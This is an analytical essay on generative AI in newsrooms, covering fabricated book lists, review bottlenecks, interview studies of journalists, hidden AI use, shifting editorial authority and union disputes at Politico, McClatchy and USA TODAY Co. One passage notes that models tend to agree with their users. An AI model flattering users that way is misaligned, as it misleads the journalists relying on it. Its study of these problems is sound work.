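In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list attributed the invented titles to real authors, including Isabel Allende. A freelancer had used AI to compile the list and had not checked it. King Features, a syndication company, sold the supplement to newspapers. The Sun-Times assumed that King Features had reviewed the supplement, so its own editors did not review it before it was printed. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same list.

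Three organisations or people could have checked the Sun-Times list, but each relied on someone earlier in the chain, and none caught the problem. A search for the titles would have revealed it within minutes. An audit of only the newsroom's own AI tools would have missed it, because the Sun-Times had bought the text as finished copy.

Rosenbaum (2026) recounts in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that his book *The Future of Truth* went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 quotations that did not stand up to scrutiny. He attributes the problem to AI. Presumably nobody compared every quotation with its source. Editors who are improving the prose read for sense, and an invented quotation can make sense, so another round of the same editing would probably not have helped.

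The third case is The Daily Beast's experiment with AI-written "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails. The failure came at or before the last check. One error is not enough to judge that check, because it might have caught 99 others.

The same problem affects any collection of incidents. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) has a running list of AI mistakes published by outlets ranging from the Mississippi Free Press to the New York Times. Such a list is a good source of realistic errors to plant in a test, but it can't show how often review fails, because it leaves out the mistakes that editors caught and those that nobody has noticed.

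### A company that doubled its output

One software company seems to have avoided the large increase in faults that a large increase in AI output should cause if people are such unreliable reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before the company adopts it.

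The average rose from 21.2 a month per active developer to 44.3. AI caused only part of this rise, and the researchers' main estimate of its effect is an increase of about 46%. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. But the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

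Over the same period, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human review has also declined outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen by about half since early 2024, including on changes with no detectable AI involvement. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79% of adopted changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

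Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, or automated reviewers may have taken over the useful part. He and colleagues' results are consistent with that, but they interpret them more cautiously, as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reverts miss many defects, as well as code that works but will be hard to maintain. Even if the share of pull requests that are reverted stays flat, the number of reverts grows as pull requests increase. Using their model, the researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose by about 40%, while pull requests rose by about 80%.

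I would not expect the reassuring half of this result to carry over to news.

Mistakes in a news summary are harder to notice than mistakes in code, because a wrong summary reads as smoothly as a right one, while software usually has to pass automated tests and faulty code often fails visibly. A company can also revert a bad code change. The nearest equivalent in news is a correction, which depends on a reader or source complaining and can't undo what people have already read. If a newsroom doubled its output and its correction rate stayed flat, that could mean its accuracy held up, or that fewer people read each story closely enough to object.

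The strain on reviewers is much more likely to carry over. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, describes a business news site where one person was writing more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per story, including any checking. The Reuters Institute reports that the Indian news site Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review because the close reading was tiring them out.

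### Norwegian newsrooms in the 2025 election

Reviewers also need to know enough to recognise a mistake. Reisjå and Løvlie studied this during Norway's September 2025 parliamentary election, at the public broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the tabloids VG and Dagbladet. They conducted 13 interviews. They spoke to four managers responsible for AI at the start of the year and again in October, and to five journalists who worked on the outlets' party quizzes, which show voters which parties agree with them most.

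The managers began with ambitious plans, most of which they scaled down or dropped:

| Plan in early 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Chatbots to replace the party quizzes (TV2, VG, Dagbladet) | Dropped, because the answers were not accurate enough and test users showed little interest |
| Live fact-checking of debates (NRK, TV2) | Not good enough to use. NRK's system could not pick out the three or so claims worth checking from about 300 in a debate |
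| Analysis of misleading narratives on TikTok (NRK) | Reduced to candidates' own videos and which of them attracted most engagement |

Journalists instead used AI behind the scenes to search party programmes, summarise policies, suggest quiz questions and simplify the language. This was less visible than a chatbot but not minor, as people completed the quizzes at NRK, VG and TV2 about six million times in total, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

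TV2 assigned its quiz to a student intern because its experienced political journalists were busy. She asked the AI tool follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong to her, but not consistently when it looked right. Inadequate checking or mistaken definitions led to four or five errors in the quiz. The tool also wrote a question about the wealth tax using "working capital", a term favoured by the tax's opponents. She did not recognise the term as loaded, but an economics journalist did when she sent the quiz round for comments, and the intern removed it.

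At Dagbladet, the quiz maker put his questions to two AI systems and checked the facts where their answers differed. This saves time but misses any error that both systems make. Colleagues then checked the quiz, but he did not know whether they had used AI. NRK's quiz maker, the most experienced of those interviewed, used AI least. He found serious errors and decided that correcting them took longer than doing the work himself.

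Reisjå and Løvlie call the underlying problem a Catch-22. Newsrooms rely on expert journalists to catch AI's mistakes, but if they give AI the work that makes journalists experts, they may eventually have nobody who can catch those mistakes. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, in which she pointed out that people lose skills they no longer practise.

The intern's case shows that a newsroom may use AI to give a job to someone who can't fully check the result, and that an expert colleague can make up for this. The interviews are weaker evidence that newsrooms lose expertise, because ten months is too short to show such a loss and the researchers did not measure anyone's skills. The newsrooms also abandoned the riskiest plans when testing went badly, which suggests that their editorial control was working. Reisjå was on leave from a job at NRK during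 the study, which helped with access but could have affected what people told her. Her co-author had no ties to the people they interviewed.

A newsroom could check whether the second half is true by repeating the planted-error test every year, with fresh errors of similar difficulty. The errors should include some that only a specialist would notice, such as the one involving "working capital". The newsroom should report results separately for staff who learned the job before the tool arrived and those who learned it afterwards. If the newer staff still catch fewer of the specialist errors after several years in the job, the newsroom could have them write some summaries and quizzes without AI and see whether they then catch more.

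## What conflicts do individual journalists face?

A newsroom's rules rarely settle how much of a particular story a model should write. An editor with eleven stories waiting may want a headline drafted by the model but dislike relying on it. People usually resolve such conflicts alone and leave no record for an auditor. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which can show how journalists think about these choices but not how often they make each one.

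### Speed against craft

Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *On Controlled Change*, interviewed 13 editors, journalists and innovation managers at Dutch news organisations, including the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC. One journalist liked how quickly AI transcribed interviews and summarised overnight news from Ukraine. An editor-in-chief said the newsroom wanted above all to be right and careful, with speed second.

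Dodds and colleagues call the Dutch approach "controlled change", meaning that journalists set the terms on which they use AI rather than rejecting it or adopting it wholesale. They write guidelines and keep revising them, try out tools, and critically assess what they can do. In one newsroom, journalists sent the IT department a wish list and met in small groups to write prompts.

This is better evidence of what newsrooms intended than of what their staff did. Some interviewees were helping to write the guidelines, and the researchers did not check whether anyone followed them. The interviews also took place between May and August 2023, when models were much weaker and less tempting to use.

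Freelancers may find it harder to put speed second. Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, interviewed 20 science journalists who were or had been freelancers. They asked about pitches, the short proposals that freelancers write, unpaid, to persuade editors to commission a story. Each participant saw clickable mock-ups of four imaginary tools and ranked them by how likely they were to use them:

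| Tool | What it would do | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch Critic | Point out problems with accuracy, clarity or bias as the journalist writes | 10 |
| Pitch Suggest | Find editors who want stories on the journalist's subjects, then draft a pitch | 5 |
| Pitch Refine | Offer set tasks, such as changing the tone of an opening | 5, shared with Pitch Assist |
| Pitch Assist | Help with any stage through an open-ended chat | 5, shared with Pitch Refine |

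Participants who preferred Pitch Suggest valued its search for opportunities more than its drafts. Participants were generally happy to let a tool look for outlets, sources and earlier coverage, as long as they chose what to use. Nearly all refused to put AI-written text directly into a pitch.

However, some participants could imagine using AI to draft if they were exhausted, feared another rejection or were working from a press release that already supplied the angle. Early-career freelancers were especially drawn to faster drafting. Nishal and colleagues see such use as a compromise forced by circumstances. It might not save time. One participant said checking an AI-written pitch against the original research was much harder than reading the research and writing the pitch.

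An auditor could look for the same compromise in a newsroom by comparing how heavily each reporter edits AI drafts on quiet and busy days. If reporters rewrite most of a draft in the morning but almost nothing in the hour before a deadline, they are probably lowering their usual standards to save time. The comparison should use similar stories, since late ones may be shorter and more routine. The auditor should also count the time spent checking and rewriting, because measuring only how quickly the first draft is produced would overstate the time saved.

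### Help against loss of skill

Many of Nishal's participants thought they would lose something even if the AI's draft was good. One said that the thinking happens while writing the first draft, so they would understand the story less well if a machine wrote it. Another compared pitching to going to the gym, which can be unpleasant but is no use if somebody else does it for you. A Dutch technology journalist objected to having a model summarise a 30-page report for much the same reason, saying he was paid to think and to review documents critically.

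Skills are also part of how journalists see themselves. A journalist at a German public broadcaster, interviewed for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, said that even a perfect tool for adapting her stories to different audiences would make her a little sad, because she enjoys that work. An audit that measured only accuracy would not detect this loss.

Journalists try to protect their skills by keeping some tasks for themselves, but they differ on which ones. Most of the science journalists would gladly have delegated the search for a suitable outlet, while one enjoyed it as a puzzle. Some wanted a tool to suggest types of people to interview instead of names, so that they would still have to think about whom they were leaving out. Others preferred to work out several angles before seeing the tool's suggestions, because the first suggestion is hard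 to forget.

One participant thought automated feedback on what an outlet wants would be a good shortcut for someone who could already work that out by reading the outlet's stories. But a beginner who always took the shortcut might never learn to judge whether the feedback was right.

These journalists were predicting a loss of skill, which interviews of about an hour, using mock-ups, could not have shown. Freelancers may worry about this more than staff reporters do, because they depend on a distinctive voice to win work. Some lost skills may not matter much. For example, few newsrooms would suffer if their reporters became slower at transcribing interviews by hand.

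A newsroom therefore has to decide which skills it needs before an auditor can test them. The regional site might choose the ability to find the news in a long council report. Twice a year, reporters could read an unfamiliar report without AI and list its main findings. Two editors could then score the lists against one they had agreed beforehand. If scores fell among the reporters who used AI summaries most, the newsroom would have reason to investigate, though those reporters might differ from their colleagues in other ways. Randomly assigning some reporters to work without summaries for several months would be a stronger test, if they agreed to it.

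### Private use against shared rules

For *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work?*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 journalists, eight editors and three senior managers at regional Chinese news organisations for 90 to 120 minutes each. They recruited 17 of the 27 people through their own networks and required everyone to have used generative AI at work, so the study cannot show how common such use is among Chinese journalists. It is more useful for explaining why people who use AI keep quiet about it.

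The journalists typically typed requests into public chatbots such as Qwen and DeepSeek, then pasted the results into shared documents. Their colleagues saw neither the request nor the original answer. Protecting journalistic values was largely left to each journalist's discretion. One journalist used AI to get started, then revised so heavily that almost nothing of its draft survived. Another avoided it for work that he thought required professional integrity.

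This secrecy made extra work for other people. One editor said he could not tell whether a reporter had used AI, so he had to check the draft as if they had. A manager described the problem as two black boxes, because editors do not know how the journalist used the model or how the model reached its answer.

Some journalists were ashamed of using AI. One compared it to cheating in an exam, even if she rewrote the text afterwards. Another thought his old-fashioned editor would conclude that he was not serious about the job, even if he had only used AI to organise his notes. Managers knew about the private use but were reluctant to write rules for it. Seven editors worried that official approval would look like an endorsement of automation. Several newsrooms had invested in their own AI systems, partly to satisfy the government, but had not worked out how colleagues should use AI together.

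The government pressure is specific to China, but private use of AI tools also occurs elsewhere. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* is based on 16 interviews, ten in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia. One participant, who had editorial and management duties at a German public broadcaster, used her own AI assistant at work despite her employer's restrictions. She said the approved tool was very good but did not do everything she needed.

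The study calls it "tool personalization" when people adapt general-purpose AI to their own judgement by choosing a model, giving it documents and developing regular ways of prompting it. When the same participant used her assistant to draft a reply to a complaint about an article on a Hungarian power station, she told it that the author was a general correspondent, not necessarily an expert in reactor safety, and specified what the reply should cover. Another participant, who had noticed that models tended to agree with their user, told them to think beyond the structure he or she had proposed.

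These are editorial decisions, but colleagues may never see them. They can also narrow a journalist's view. When one participant researched a subject she had covered before, the AI returned only her own earlier stories. That was easy to notice, but most omissions are not. The researchers asked three AI systems an open question that a publicly available German investigation could answer. Two failed to find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones, but all three answered correctly once they had the link. This single illustrative case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that the accuracy of an answer can depend heavily on what a journalist happens to supply.

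An auditor could give several reporters the same research question, let them use their normal tools, and then compare the sources each reporter finds. The newsroom could also invite staff to share the standing instructions they give their AI assistants. Colleagues might copy useful instructions, and an editor might notice that someone's assistant consults only government websites.

### Responsibility for text one did not write

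Private use of AI makes it easy to decide whom to blame. One of the Chinese managers said that if something goes wrong while everyone is using AI unofficially, the individual journalist is responsible. If the newsroom published a policy, the journalist could reply, "I was just following the policy." Some of these journalists thought this was unfair, and one said that the lack of clear rules let organisations shift risks onto individuals.

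The manager is right that a vague policy could leave nobody responsible. But the newsroom also benefits from the faster work, so it is hard to justify leaving all the risk with the person who did it.

In the study of Germany, China and Malaysia, six participants still said that a human author or editor should answer for AI errors, although most were discussing hypothetical cases. One described a real case in which a journalist had to leave her position over an AI-generated image in a news report. The participant felt sorry for the journalist, who had been busy and stressed, but thought the outcome was right because journalists "own our stories". A more junior participant in China said that limited pay and resources restricted how much they could verify, and that at best they could show that every sentence had a source.

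The study compares this with what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest to a failure in a partly automated system can absorb the blame for it, despite having had little power to prevent it. The participant who used her own assistant thought that management should generally be responsible for AI errors, unless an employee had been negligent or had skipped the approval procedure. That exception could cover many cases if the approved tools are inadequate and managers expect the speed that AI makes possible. Another participant's manager had told staff who were short of ideas to ask AI and come back with a dozen questions.

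European law also relies on a responsible person. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that has gone through human review or editorial control if someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Naming a responsible person does not show that they could have caught a mistake.

An auditor could take a sample of published stories and ask whether the person responsible for each one knew that AI had been used, could see its original output, had time to check it and was free to reject it. The reporter whose name was on the library story did not know AI had been used and could not see its original output. The auditor could also look at what happened after past mistakes. If reporters received warnings while nobody reviewed the workload or the tool's settings, the newsroom was probably blaming reporters for faults in the system.

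### Is resistance a failure to adapt?

Managers often see reluctance to use AI as a problem to overcome. Mayhew's article on "cultural resistance" draws on a survey, the *Future Newsrooms Study 2026*, by Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues (2026). FT Strategies, a consultancy, and WAN-IFRA produced the study with support from Arc XP, which sells publishing software. Mayhew's article is labelled "Partner Content" and "In association with FT Strategies". In *The newsroom playbook is changing. Is yours?* (2026), Arc XP promotes the study by saying that the biggest barriers to AI adoption are human, not technical. FT Strategies and Arc XP both stand to gain if publishers believe that, which is a good reason to look at what the survey asked, though it does not make the figures wrong.

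The survey ran in March and April 2026. Only 216 of the 448 respondents answered the question about what was preventing wider use of AI, and they could choose more than one answer:

| Barrier | Share of the 216 |
|---|---|
| Lack of technical skills or AI expertise | 61% |
| Cultural resistance or scepticism | 52% |
| Unclear uses or strategy | 45% |
| Not enough money | 29% |
| Limited data infrastructure | 28% |
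| Lack of clear ethical or editorial guidelines | 27% |
| Legal, compliance or copyright concerns | 21% |
| Union agreements or labour constraints | 7% |

Mayhew writes that 52% called cultural resistance or scepticism the biggest barrier, but the respondents did not rank the barriers. The 52% amounts to about 112 people, a quarter of the full sample. Most were managers describing their staff's attitudes, and the survey did not include the staff. The answer also covers both reporters who dislike any change and reporters who have tested a tool and found it unreliable.

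Lambertini and colleagues treat the resistance as "a framing problem" and suggest involving journalists in decisions about technology. Some evidence supports the view that sceptics have failed to keep up. Freja Sofia Kalderén, a development editor at the Nordic publisher Bonnier News, kept meeting colleagues who had tried AI and concluded that it could not do the job. The company ran workshops on what AI is and can do, and use rose afterwards. Models have improved so much that someone who sensibly rejected one in 2023 could be badly wrong about what is available now.

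Journalists may instead be exercising professional judgement about risk. The science journalists accepted AI for some tasks and gave reasons for refusing it for others. Similarly, 78% of the survey's respondents said that their newsrooms used AI in some way for transcription and translation, but use was much lower for work that could directly damage the newsroom's reputation.

This pattern does not settle the matter, because transcription is boring as well as relatively safe. Journalists may be keeping the parts of the job they enjoy, or protecting their livelihoods. One of the Chinese managers described a prominent newsroom that asked its journalists to submit ten of their best articles to train a writing system. Almost none did, because they feared losing control of their work and being replaced by the system. Their response was reasonable, and it did not depend on a misunderstanding of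 the technology or a judgement about its accuracy.

A newsroom could test these explanations. It could ask staff how often they think the tool makes serious mistakes in each of several jobs and whether they would use it for that job, then measure the real error rates:

- If people are most reluctant where the tool makes the most serious mistakes, they are probably judging the risk well.
- If they greatly overestimate the errors, and become more willing to use the tool after seeing the results, they had probably fallen behind.
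- If they accept that the tool is accurate but still refuse, the objection is about something else, such as jobs, authorship or enjoyment of the work.

The newsroom should also ask enthusiasts the same questions, since they may be underestimating the errors. Higher use after training would not by itself show that the sceptics were wrong, because training can also make people overconfident. Bonnier's workshops were voluntary, so we can learn little from them about the people who stayed away.

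Involving journalists in decisions about technology seems worthwhile. Where journalists took part, 13% of the survey's respondents had no confidence in their newsroom's tools, compared with 32% where they did not. Involvement may have reassured people, or journalists' objections may have led to better purchases. Well-run newsrooms may also tend both to consult their staff and to have good tools.

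### Finding unapproved use

An auditor who starts from an inventory of official tools will miss unapproved use. The regional site's inventory might list the headline tool and a transcription service, but not the chatbot on a reporter's phone. Editors could also distort the site's headline trial by using private chatbots during the shifts without drafts.

*How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* warns that restricting unapproved tools can push their use further out of view if the approved tools do not meet people's needs. Punishing people who admit to using them can also drive that use out of view. If the site disciplined the first reporter who owned up, its next survey would probably find less unapproved use even if use had not fallen. The interviews support this explanation of why people hide their use, but do not measure how much punishment changes what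 people disclose.

The site could promise not to punish past use that people disclose, and have an outsider ask the questions. Asking reporters to describe how they produced their last three stories would probably reveal more than asking whether they had broken the rules.

A method known as randomised response gives people more protection. Each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes", whatever the truth, while those who get tails answer honestly whether they have used an unapproved AI tool in the past month. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If *p* is the true share of users, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

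share answering "yes" = 0.5 + 0.5*p*

Suppose 39 of 60 staff (65%) answer "yes". About 30 would have done so because of the coin, leaving nine "yes" answers among the other 30 staff, so an estimated 30% of staff use unapproved tools. The coin adds so much uncertainty that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 54%, which is almost useless to a single small newsroom. Ten similar newsrooms with 600 staff between them could narrow it to about 22% to 38%. The method also fails if people do not trust it and answer "no" whatever the coin shows.

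Once a newsroom knows roughly which AI tools its staff use, it has to decide how much to record. One of the Chinese managers wanted the newsroom's system to store every prompt, draft and revision automatically. An editor in the same study agreed that he needed to know how reporters used AI, but said that monitoring all their chats would be an outrageous invasion of privacy. Full logging would also give reporters another reason to use AI on their phones instead. A short note with each story, naming the tool, what it did and what the reporter checked, would give editors most of the information they need and be much less intrusive.

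The promise not to punish people needs limits. Using a chatbot to tidy up a press release puts nobody at risk, but a reporter who pastes in notes from a confidential source may have exposed that person, and the newsroom needs to know quickly so that it can warn them. It should therefore tell staff in advance which information must never go into an outside tool, and that reporting a mistake promptly will count in their favour.

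## Who gains and loses authority in the newsroom?

A reporter can decide privately whether to ask a chatbot for help, but the company decides whether to put one on the newspaper's website. Company decisions like this divide journalists from technologists, staff from managers, editors from owners, and local newsrooms from their parent companies, mostly over who has editorial authority.

Sorrentino and colleagues divide authority into decision rights, standing to be believed, and responsibility. Decision rights cover which stories an organisation publishes and how it orders and frames them. Journalists get their standing from their credentials, their checking, and the conventions of news writing. Different people can hold different parts. At the regional site, the library story relied on the reporter's standing, but she had no say over the headline.

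### How authority might move without a decision

Sorrentino and colleagues claim that authority is gradually passing from journalists to LLMs, although no newsroom policy grants it to them. They call this internal migration and attribute it to six mechanisms that work together:

- People tend to defer to a machine's output.
- A fluent, polite model leads them to treat it like a colleague.
- The model can copy a news organisation's style, down to phrases such as "according to sources".
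- Text in house style has normally been past an editor, so journalists assume that the model's text reflects the newsroom's values too.
- The tool's place in the workflow makes it easier to accept a draft than to start again.
- Nobody can see how the model made its choices, and its explanations, for example that a framing "serves the public interest", create false confidence.

The journalist goes from writing drafts to approving them, but is still responsible for them. If the night editor accepts nearly every headline the tool drafts, the tool's wording determines whether a vote to consult on a closure is reported as a decision to close, even though the editor never agreed to give it that role.

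The claim rests on a review of 209 publications and other records, not on new observations in newsrooms. Some of the studies it cites found that journalists went along with algorithms they knew to be unreliable, and that experts produced fewer new ideas when software supplied suggestions first. These findings support the separate mechanisms reasonably well but provide less support for the combined effect. Sorrentino and colleagues accept that other reviewers might have organised the same material differently.

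A high acceptance rate would not prove the claim, because the drafts may be good. The regional site's headline trial includes shifts when editors see no drafts. If the tool still wrote drafts on those shifts but the system hid them, the site could compare them with the headlines editors wrote on their own. Suppose editors lead with the same fact as the draft in 50% of stories when it is hidden and 85% when they can see it. Seeing the draft would then change the emphasis of about 35 headlines in every 100, even if all of them were accurate.

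In most of the disputes below, authority moved because a manager made a decision that staff could identify and object to. The claim is therefore incomplete, since people also take authority from other people, but these disputes don't refute it. Labour disputes are a poor place to look for gradual change, because a union can file a grievance about a product launch but not about an editor's slowly changing habits.

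### Journalists and technologists

Whoever turns a journalist's request into software makes editorial choices along the way. For *It Might be Technically Impressive, But It's Practically Useless to us*, researchers interviewed 17 journalists, six AI technologists and three data annotators (who label the examples a model learns from) at five leading Chinese news organisations. Nine of the 26 then attended three workshops on how the groups could work together better.

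The journalists and technologists lacked a shared language. One journalist asked for a tool to "enhance news fairness" but gave only vague replies when the technologist asked whether that meant equal representation or unbiased wording. Another technologist tried to reduce selective exposure, people's habit of choosing news that fits their views, by building a system that recommended more varied articles. The journalist had wanted readers to engage with other perspectives and was unhappy that the recommendations just looked more random.

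Journalists had most of the formal power. They often made the main decisions before technologists joined a project, and one technologist kept quiet about better solutions because of an unspoken rule that journalists know best. But technologists led the design work, and one newsroom had deliberately reduced journalists' involvement in it to avoid mistakes. As a result, technologists had little say over which tools to build but considerable influence over what "fair" meant in them. One technologist had to guess what journalists wanted and used the standard measures from computer science. The technologists did not learn why journalists had found their earlier tools useless until the workshops.

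The annotators had even less say. One spent ten hours a day labelling news data without knowing what it was for. None of the three had attended a formal meeting about a tool's design or been asked about problems in the data. Yet if a newsroom trains a program to recognise important stories, the annotators' decisions about borderline examples affect which stories it picks. They may also be the first to notice that a label makes no sense.

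The researchers found most participants through personal contacts and chose organisations that already had technical teams. Chinese journalists also face political consequences for mistakes, which gives them an extra reason to keep control. The balance can differ elsewhere. In earlier research on news recommendation cited by the study, developers and data scientists dominated because they worked largely apart from journalists.

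Workshop participants suggested shared glossaries and rough prototypes that journalists could try early. Prototypes seem more promising, because people who can't define fairness may still recognise an unfair result. The encyclopedia's editors similarly discovered their rules by reacting to bad answers. The researchers tested neither idea.

Sorrentino and colleagues report that journalists also worry about knowledge silos, where technical expertise collects in specialised teams that the rest of the newsroom can't follow. Their review does not measure how common silos are. The Chinese study cites a 2017 survey of more than 2,700 newsroom employees in 130 countries. Only 5% of them had a degree in a technology-related field, and only 9% of newsroom technologists had one in journalism or communications, though degrees are a crude measure of what people know. Some of the organisations in *Do We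 Care About Personalization and Explainability?* had visualisation tools that helped engineers explain their recommendation systems to the newsroom, but daily operations usually took priority over this work.

An auditor can test for a silo by asking who can change a tool's instructions. At the regional site, a news editor and an engineer could separately write down what the headline tool's instruction requires of the model, and the auditor would compare both answers with the actual text. If only the engineer is right, the editor has formal authority to set the standard but little in practice.

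### The Politico arbitration

At Politico, managers and staff fought over who may introduce AI tools. The PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, agreed its first contract in 2024. According to a statement from the guild's parent union, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

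Live Summaries, one of the two products in the dispute, put AI-written updates on Politico's homepage during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. Techdirt's *Politico's Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked 'AI' Continues To Go Terribly* quotes an account of two of its failures. Live Summaries misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother, and Politico removed the post without publishing a correction. It also repeated JD Vance's phrase "illegal immigrants", which Politico's own writers may not use.

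The other product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote 500-word reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to Politico journalists' work. Semafor's *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* reports that when a staff member asked the tool about the lobbying of two invented groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, it wrote a plausible report. This test shows that the tool could invent things, but not how often it misled subscribers who asked sensible questions.

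The guild began filing grievances in August 2024, and the case reached a hearing in July 2025. Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, argued that Report-Builder was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) reports that management therefore held that the newsroom's usual standards did not apply. Asked whether he would publish the faulty output, Schatz said he would not publish it as an article "because it's not an article", according to MediaPost.

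Schatz was partly right. Nobody expects an editor to approve every page of search results, and subscribers who query a database may understand that no reporter wrote the answer. But these reports carried Politico's brand and cited its reporters. If Schatz's argument held, a company could take any product out of editorial control by having another department build it. An auditor should classify a tool by what readers see, regardless of who made it.

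On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its contract with the guild over both products. It had not given the guild notice or a chance to bargain, and it had published the output without human editing. He accepted that AI was faster, but found that in these two uses it was less accurate and accountable than people. Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision, and that Politico had to adapt quickly because technology companies were changing how people find news (full statement in Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*). In May 2026 NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced that, after months of negotiation, the company had agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries.

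Most of the published detail about the ruling comes from the winning side. The ruling interprets one contract, so it gives no rights to journalists elsewhere, and it was not a general verdict on AI. The winners still waited 21 months from the first grievance to the agreement to close the tools. A newsroom's rules should therefore specify whether a tool stays on during a dispute.

Politico's managers launched Live Summaries outside the normal publishing system, where no editor had to approve a post. The case does not fit internal migration well, because editors did not gradually come to trust the tool.

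### Bylines, jobs and the 2026 disputes

In the week that the guild announced its victory, the NewsGuild, which represents about 27,000 US journalists, launched a national campaign called News Not Slop. The union wants AI to assist with journalism but not to create original work, and it wants journalists to have the final say over what is published. It accepts some uses, such as searching through hundreds of thousands of emails for an investigation.

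Several of the disputes that followed were about bylines. McClatchy, which owns local newspapers across the United States, introduced a "content scaling agent", built on Anthropic's Claude, that turns reporters' stories into versions for particular audiences. Unions at several of its papers filed grievances, saying that the company had not given the notice their contracts required for major technological changes. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) found that the labels on these stories depended partly on whether the newsroom had a union. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, named the reporter and added that AI had helped to produce the story. At the unionised Sacramento Bee, reporters withheld their names, so the byline named only the editor.

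Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told staff at a training session that it hurt to let AI take the credit for their "blood, sweat, and tears". Ariane Lange, a reporter at the Bee, said she and her colleagues did not want readers to think they had approved the AI versions. Both are right, since a byline gives credit and signals approval. A label could separate the two by naming the reporter whose work the story is based on and the editor who approved the AI version.

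Refusing a byline may also put reporters at a disadvantage. At the Idaho Statesman, reporters feared that colleagues who accepted the AI versions would get more page views, which managers track. An auditor should ask what happens to people who use their right to refuse.

At the New York Times, the union wanted its contract to require human oversight of any use of AI. The paper's published principles already forbid the newsroom from using generative AI without human guidance and review, but management did not want to put this in a contract, arguing that it needed flexibility as the technology changed. After staff at ProPublica held a one-day strike partly over AI, its chief product and brand officer, Tyson Evans, similarly said it was too soon to make explicit guarantees in a contract lasting several years.

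That is a serious objection to banning particular uses for years at a time, because AI is improving so fast. It is a much weaker objection to a right to notice like Politico's, which lets a company introduce anything as long as it tells staff and bargains first. A human-oversight clause falls between the two, because it permits better models but rules out products that publish without an editor. The important difference between a principle and a contract is that management can rewrite a principle alone.

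Jobs were the main issue when union members picketed the Seattle Times building on 30 September 2026. *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026) reports that the company had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. The union wanted a guarantee that AI would not replace anyone in the newsroom, and said that copy editors and photographers remained unprotected. Because the company could keep its promise about who writes stories and still use AI to check them, an auditor should look closely at any plan to replace copy editors. But the union's demand would apply even if AI did the work well, so measuring error rates cannot settle whether a company owes its staff that protection.

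In October 2026, journalists at two Ohio newspapers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, withheld their bylines from stories that featured a chatbot called DeeperDive. They planned to do so for 14 days, a period that included the November elections. USA TODAY Co., which owns both papers, had added the chatbot to their websites to summarise their coverage. NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) says that DeeperDive had invented facts, and that in one story it replaced a murder suspect's name with the reporter's. The journalists wanted USA TODAY Co. to pause the tool and follow its own policy, which requires a "human in the loop" before the company publishes computer-generated content.

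NewsGuild's statement includes no reply from the company and no estimate of how many summaries were wrong, but the conflict with the policy doesn't depend on the error rate. If DeeperDive writes its answers on demand, like the encyclopedia's chatbot, no editor can check them first. The company would have to limit DeeperDive to summaries that someone had checked, or admit that its policy does not cover chatbots.

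The Ohio journalists could not stop DeeperDive, but they could withhold their bylines so that their names did not lend it credibility. This gave them some power, but the chatbot can keep running under stories without bylines. Most US journalists have no union to organise such a protest. CJR cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which only about one in six belonged to one.

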